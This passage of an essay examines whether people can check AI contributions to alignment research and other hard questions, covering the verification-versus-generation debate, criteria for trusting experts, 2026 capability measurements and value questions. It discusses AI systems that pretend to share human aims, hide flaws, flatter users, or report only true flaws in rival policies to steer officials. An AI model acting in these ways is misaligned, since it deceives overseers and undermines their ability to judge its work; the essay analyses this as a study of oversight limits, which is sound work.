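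The post's author replied to Yudkowsky with a plan that proceeds in small steps. A system that can do three months of a top researcher's work helps build one that can do six months of it, and so on, so that no system has to judge another far beyond itself. Another commenter objected that many short pieces of work do not add up to one long one, because some reasoning has to happen in sequence. The author conceded that the plan was inefficient and mainly an illustration.

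The author's more realistic proposal is to train AI mostly on tasks with known answers, then watch how it changes its views in response to evidence. If it seems to do this as reasonably as the most reasonable people, and isn't just pretending to share their aims, its conclusions after long work should be about as good as theirs would have been. This is a sensible way to estimate b without judging the conclusions. But people must still recognise good reasoning, and they can observe it only on matters they can follow. A system that was pretending would look the same to them, and the author calls detecting such pretence the main problem people have to solve.

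### Is checking easier than finding?

Christiano, one of the main developers of training on human feedback, disputes the claim that people could not check AI's contributions to alignment research. He wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that the claim fits badly with practical experience of research, where "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". For example, confirming that a quantum computer works is much easier than building one, and many physicists who can test general relativity against observations could never have devised it.

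John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks such examples are a biased selection. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he points out that the familiar examples from computer science belong to NP, the class of problems whose answers are by definition easy to check. The intuition then amounts to "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation". His counterexample is the halting problem, since anyone can write a program that stops, but no method can tell, for every program, whether it stops. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth calls this the main difference between his outlook and Christiano's. If he believed that checking is generally easy, he would also think it sensible to hand alignment research to AI.

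One reply to the halting example is that a customer does not have to accept every correct answer. A commenter on Wentworth's post compares it to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take precise instruments, but the customer can just ask for a taller one. In the same way, someone who wants a program that halts can reject any program that does not obviously do so. This reply works when the supplier is cooperative, but a supplier who wants to deceive will deliver a program whose halting looks obvious but isn't.

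Computer security is a better test, because an attacker needs to hide only one flaw, while a reviewer has to search everywhere. The same commenter accepts this but replies that people can easily confirm a security hole once shown where it is. For instance, laypeople can fairly easily recognise entries to a contest for writing innocent-looking malicious code as malicious after someone explains the trick. Jan Leike, in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, likewise proposes that language models point out possible bugs for people to check.

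A third participant in the discussion pointed out the gap in this reply. Repeatedly confirming and fixing reported flaws never establishes that none are left. Confirming that a plan has no hidden flaws is like confirming that a formula has no solution, and there may be no short proof of that.

Much of the dispute comes from assuming that because judging an answer is easier than producing one, it is easy enough to do reliably. Suppose that only one alignment proposal in 100 would work, and that judges accept 90% of the proposals that would work and 5% of the others. These judges are far better at judging proposals than anyone is at making them. Yet out of 1,000 proposals, they accept 9 that would work and about 50 that wouldn't, so only about 15% of the proposals they accept would work.

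More checking may solve the problem. If a second panel is equally good and its mistakes are independent of the first panel's, about 77% of the proposals that pass both would work. Adding a third such panel raises this to 98%. But if 20 of the 50 bad proposals share a flaw that no panel looks for, those 20 pass every round, and bad proposals always outnumber good ones among those that pass. Christiano's examples are mostly like the first case, and Yudkowsky's essay contest is like the second. Training on approval also tends to produce the second case, because it selects for whatever the judges let through.

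In ordinary research, people discover many of their shared blind spots when they try to use a result and it fails. Christiano doubts that alignment research will get enough of this feedback. He thinks companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, which would leave people "unusually reliant on careful reasoning rather than empirical feedback loops" for some of the biggest questions. He still expects people to learn a lot from experiments, including some on small systems built to fail in the ways people fear large ones will.

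Christiano is therefore probably right about most research, but his comparison is weakest for the proposals that worry Yudkowsky most. Yudkowsky's argument is strong against training on approval alone, but weaker against training that combines approval, experiments and tasks with known answers. Tests on smaller systems can partly show how well that combination works.

### How a novice can choose between experts

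People who cannot judge an answer can sometimes judge who gave it. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. Hardwig had suggested that a layperson's trust in experts must be partly blind, and Goldman answered by listing five kinds of evidence that a novice can use:

1. The arguments that the experts give, including how well they answer each other.
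2. Whether other experts agree with them.
3. How people qualified to judge the experts rate them, for example through degrees and prizes.
4. The experts' interests and biases.
5. The experts' track records.

A convincing argument is weaker evidence of expertise when it comes from an AI than when it comes from a person. Goldman accepts that a novice often cannot assess an expert's premises, but suggests that the novice may notice when one of two experts can answer every objection and the other cannot. This is evidence of expertise only if non-experts find it hard to sound convincing. Language models write fluently on almost any subject, and training on approval can make them more convincing without making them more accurate. Debate restores some of the value of arguments by rewarding a second system for attacking them.

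Agreement among experts counts as evidence only to the extent that they reach their views independently. Suppose an expert is three times as likely to endorse a true claim as a false one, and the novice starts with even odds. If three experts independently endorse the claim, the odds become 27 to 1, or about 96%. If two of them just repeat the first, the odds stay at 3 to 1, or 75%. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru says. Three copies of one AI model are in much the same position. Models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, so their agreement is also weaker evidence than it appears.

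Ratings by qualified people, which help novices choose human experts, also work fairly well for AI. Independent organisations test leading AI models on thousands of questions, more than almost any human professional has to answer. But these organisations can only mark questions whose correct answers they can recognise, so their ratings are least informative on the questions where novices most need them.

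Biases may be easier to investigate in AI than in people. A novice usually can't find out whether an economist would have given a different client different advice, but anyone can ask a chatbot the same question twice, stating opposite opinions, and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the chatbot's answers are biased toward what users want to hear. If the answer stays the same, the test rules out only that bias, not others, including any that serve the company that built the chatbot.

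Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence. Someone who knows no astronomy cannot assess an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse when it is made, but can check it by looking at the sky on the predicted date. The same method works for AI, as AlphaFold's record shows. Track records are much less help to a government judging a thirty-year economic policy.

### Does the limit show in practice?

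If people can train AI only on what they can recognise, AI should be improving faster on tasks that are easy to check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their main evidence is an experiment described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). Researchers gave the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI to leading AI agents, systems that can carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the researchers who wrote the original papers firmly rejected what the agents wrote.

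Two papers are a small sample. The authors had also answered the questions themselves, which made them hard to fool but might have biased them against a different approach.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published a broader set of results in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measure progress by how long the tasks that models can complete would take a skilled person. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), that length was doubling every four months for leading models in METR's original results. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, but performance on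 some of those tasks is still low. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

AI can improve quickly at open-ended work even while falling further behind its performance on checkable work. Suppose the length of task that AI can handle doubles every four months for checkable work and every eight months for open-ended work. After two years, the first has grown 64-fold and the second 8-fold, so the ratio between them has grown 8-fold. Todd (2026) argues in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* that people confuse being worse at something with not improving quickly. He estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check, partly because skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others.

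Neither side's evidence shows a recognition ceiling. AI failed to find good answers, but the researchers who rejected the AI-written papers and the METR staff who found the evaluations useless recognised the failure. Such verdicts are hard to use in training because they take expert time, whereas a program can mark a million pieces of code overnight. Money or better AI graders might ease this practical limit.

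If there were a real ceiling, people would accept bad research as good or reject good research as bad, and scores based on their verdicts would not reveal it. Suppose a benchmark of philosophical arguments uses experts' ratings as its answer key. A model could approach a perfect score by agreeing with the experts, but a model that reasoned better than them would lose marks wherever it corrected their mistakes. Todd's forecast that AI could become superhuman at many hard-to-check tasks within about four years may be right, but tests like this could not confirm it.

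### Answers that help without being certified

AI can often be useful even when most of its answers are wrong. Suppose an AI system suggests compounds that might work as drugs, each test costs £1,000, and each success is worth £200,000. If one suggestion in 100 works, a success costs £100,000 on average, and the system is well worth using. If only one in 1,000 works, a success costs £1 million on average, which is more than it is worth. Heidari and Mohseni accordingly let AI propose hypotheses and candidate treatments for people to test.

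A defender of the original premise can fairly reply that people recognise the right compound by testing it. But the example still shows that people can use a source whose answers they can't judge when they first hear them. The suggestions are useful because they make each test more likely to succeed.

Some help, such as a suggestion about where to look, can't be right or wrong. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had generally believed the conjecture for eighty years. Park describes how the model used class field towers, a tool from a distant part of number theory. If the model had only suggested looking at class field towers, without producing a proof, nobody could have certified the suggestion, but experts who followed it might have found the disproof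 themselves.

An AI system's objections can improve a decision even when nobody can recognise the best option. Suppose a government is considering ten economic policies, one of which is best, and an AI system points out fatal errors in six of the others. One counts the same tax revenue twice, for example, and another relies on a trade agreement that has expired. Officials can check each error in an afternoon and rule out those six policies. A random choice among the remaining four has a 25% chance of being the best policy, up from 10%.

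Park proposes extending this kind of checking by requiring AI systems to state the claims behind an important decision in a form that a program can check. That would catch the tax revenue counted twice. As Park acknowledges, a valid proof can still start from false premises or answer a badly chosen question, so the check would not show whether the economic growth forecast was any good.

Checkable help can also mislead. Every real policy has some flaws, so a system that aimed to get one policy adopted could report true and serious flaws in the other nine and omit the flaws in that one. The officials would confirm every statement and still choose the policy the system favoured. They can partly guard against this by asking for the strongest objections to every option and by consulting several different systems. Consulting several systems helps less if they share a bias, which also makes their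 agreement weaker evidence than it appears.

### Questions of value

For some questions, people disagree about what would make an answer correct. Suppose one policy would raise average income by 20% but leave the incomes of the poorest tenth unchanged, while another would raise everyone's income by 12%. Even if an AI predicted both results perfectly, its predictions would not settle which policy is better.

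On one view, some moral truths hold whatever anybody thinks. If so, the acceptance model applies in principle, because an answer can be right even if everyone rejects it. In many societies that kept slaves, most free people accepted slavery, and most people now think they were mistaken. An AI system might be right about a moral question on which we are similarly mistaken. But there is no agreed answer key for such questions, so we could not measure b, t or f. People would have to judge the system's arguments, just as opponents of slavery asked others to judge theirs when they appealed to principles that slaveholders already claimed to believe.

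Heidari and Mohseni take a different view of at least one kind of value question, which is what science should study and what its findings mean for people. Following the philosopher Philip Kitcher, they hold that the people affected settle such questions by deliberating rather than by discovering facts. They compare an AI that knows everybody's values to one that can predict an election with certainty. Announcing the predicted winner would not replace the election, because the winner's authority comes from people deliberating and voting.

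If deliberation is part of what makes an answer right, it is hard to imagine a permanent ceiling on recognising that answer, because it would not be fully settled until people had reached it. But if a system deceived people into agreeing with its answer, their agreement would not make it right, just as rigging a vote does not give the winner authority. The persuasive source in the third case of the acceptance model is therefore a danger on this view too.

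Heidari and Mohseni still welcome AI systems that collect people's preferences and propose priorities, provided that people set the standards, can give reasons for what they adopt, and keep the power to say no. Their argument is convincing for decisions a community makes together. It applies less directly to someone who privately asks a chatbot whether to move a parent into a care home, since that person doesn't need a vote to authorise the choice. The chatbot may help most by mentioning something the person had overlooked, such as what the parent would lose by leaving their neighbours. The person can weigh that loss without knowing whether the chatbot's overall advice is right.
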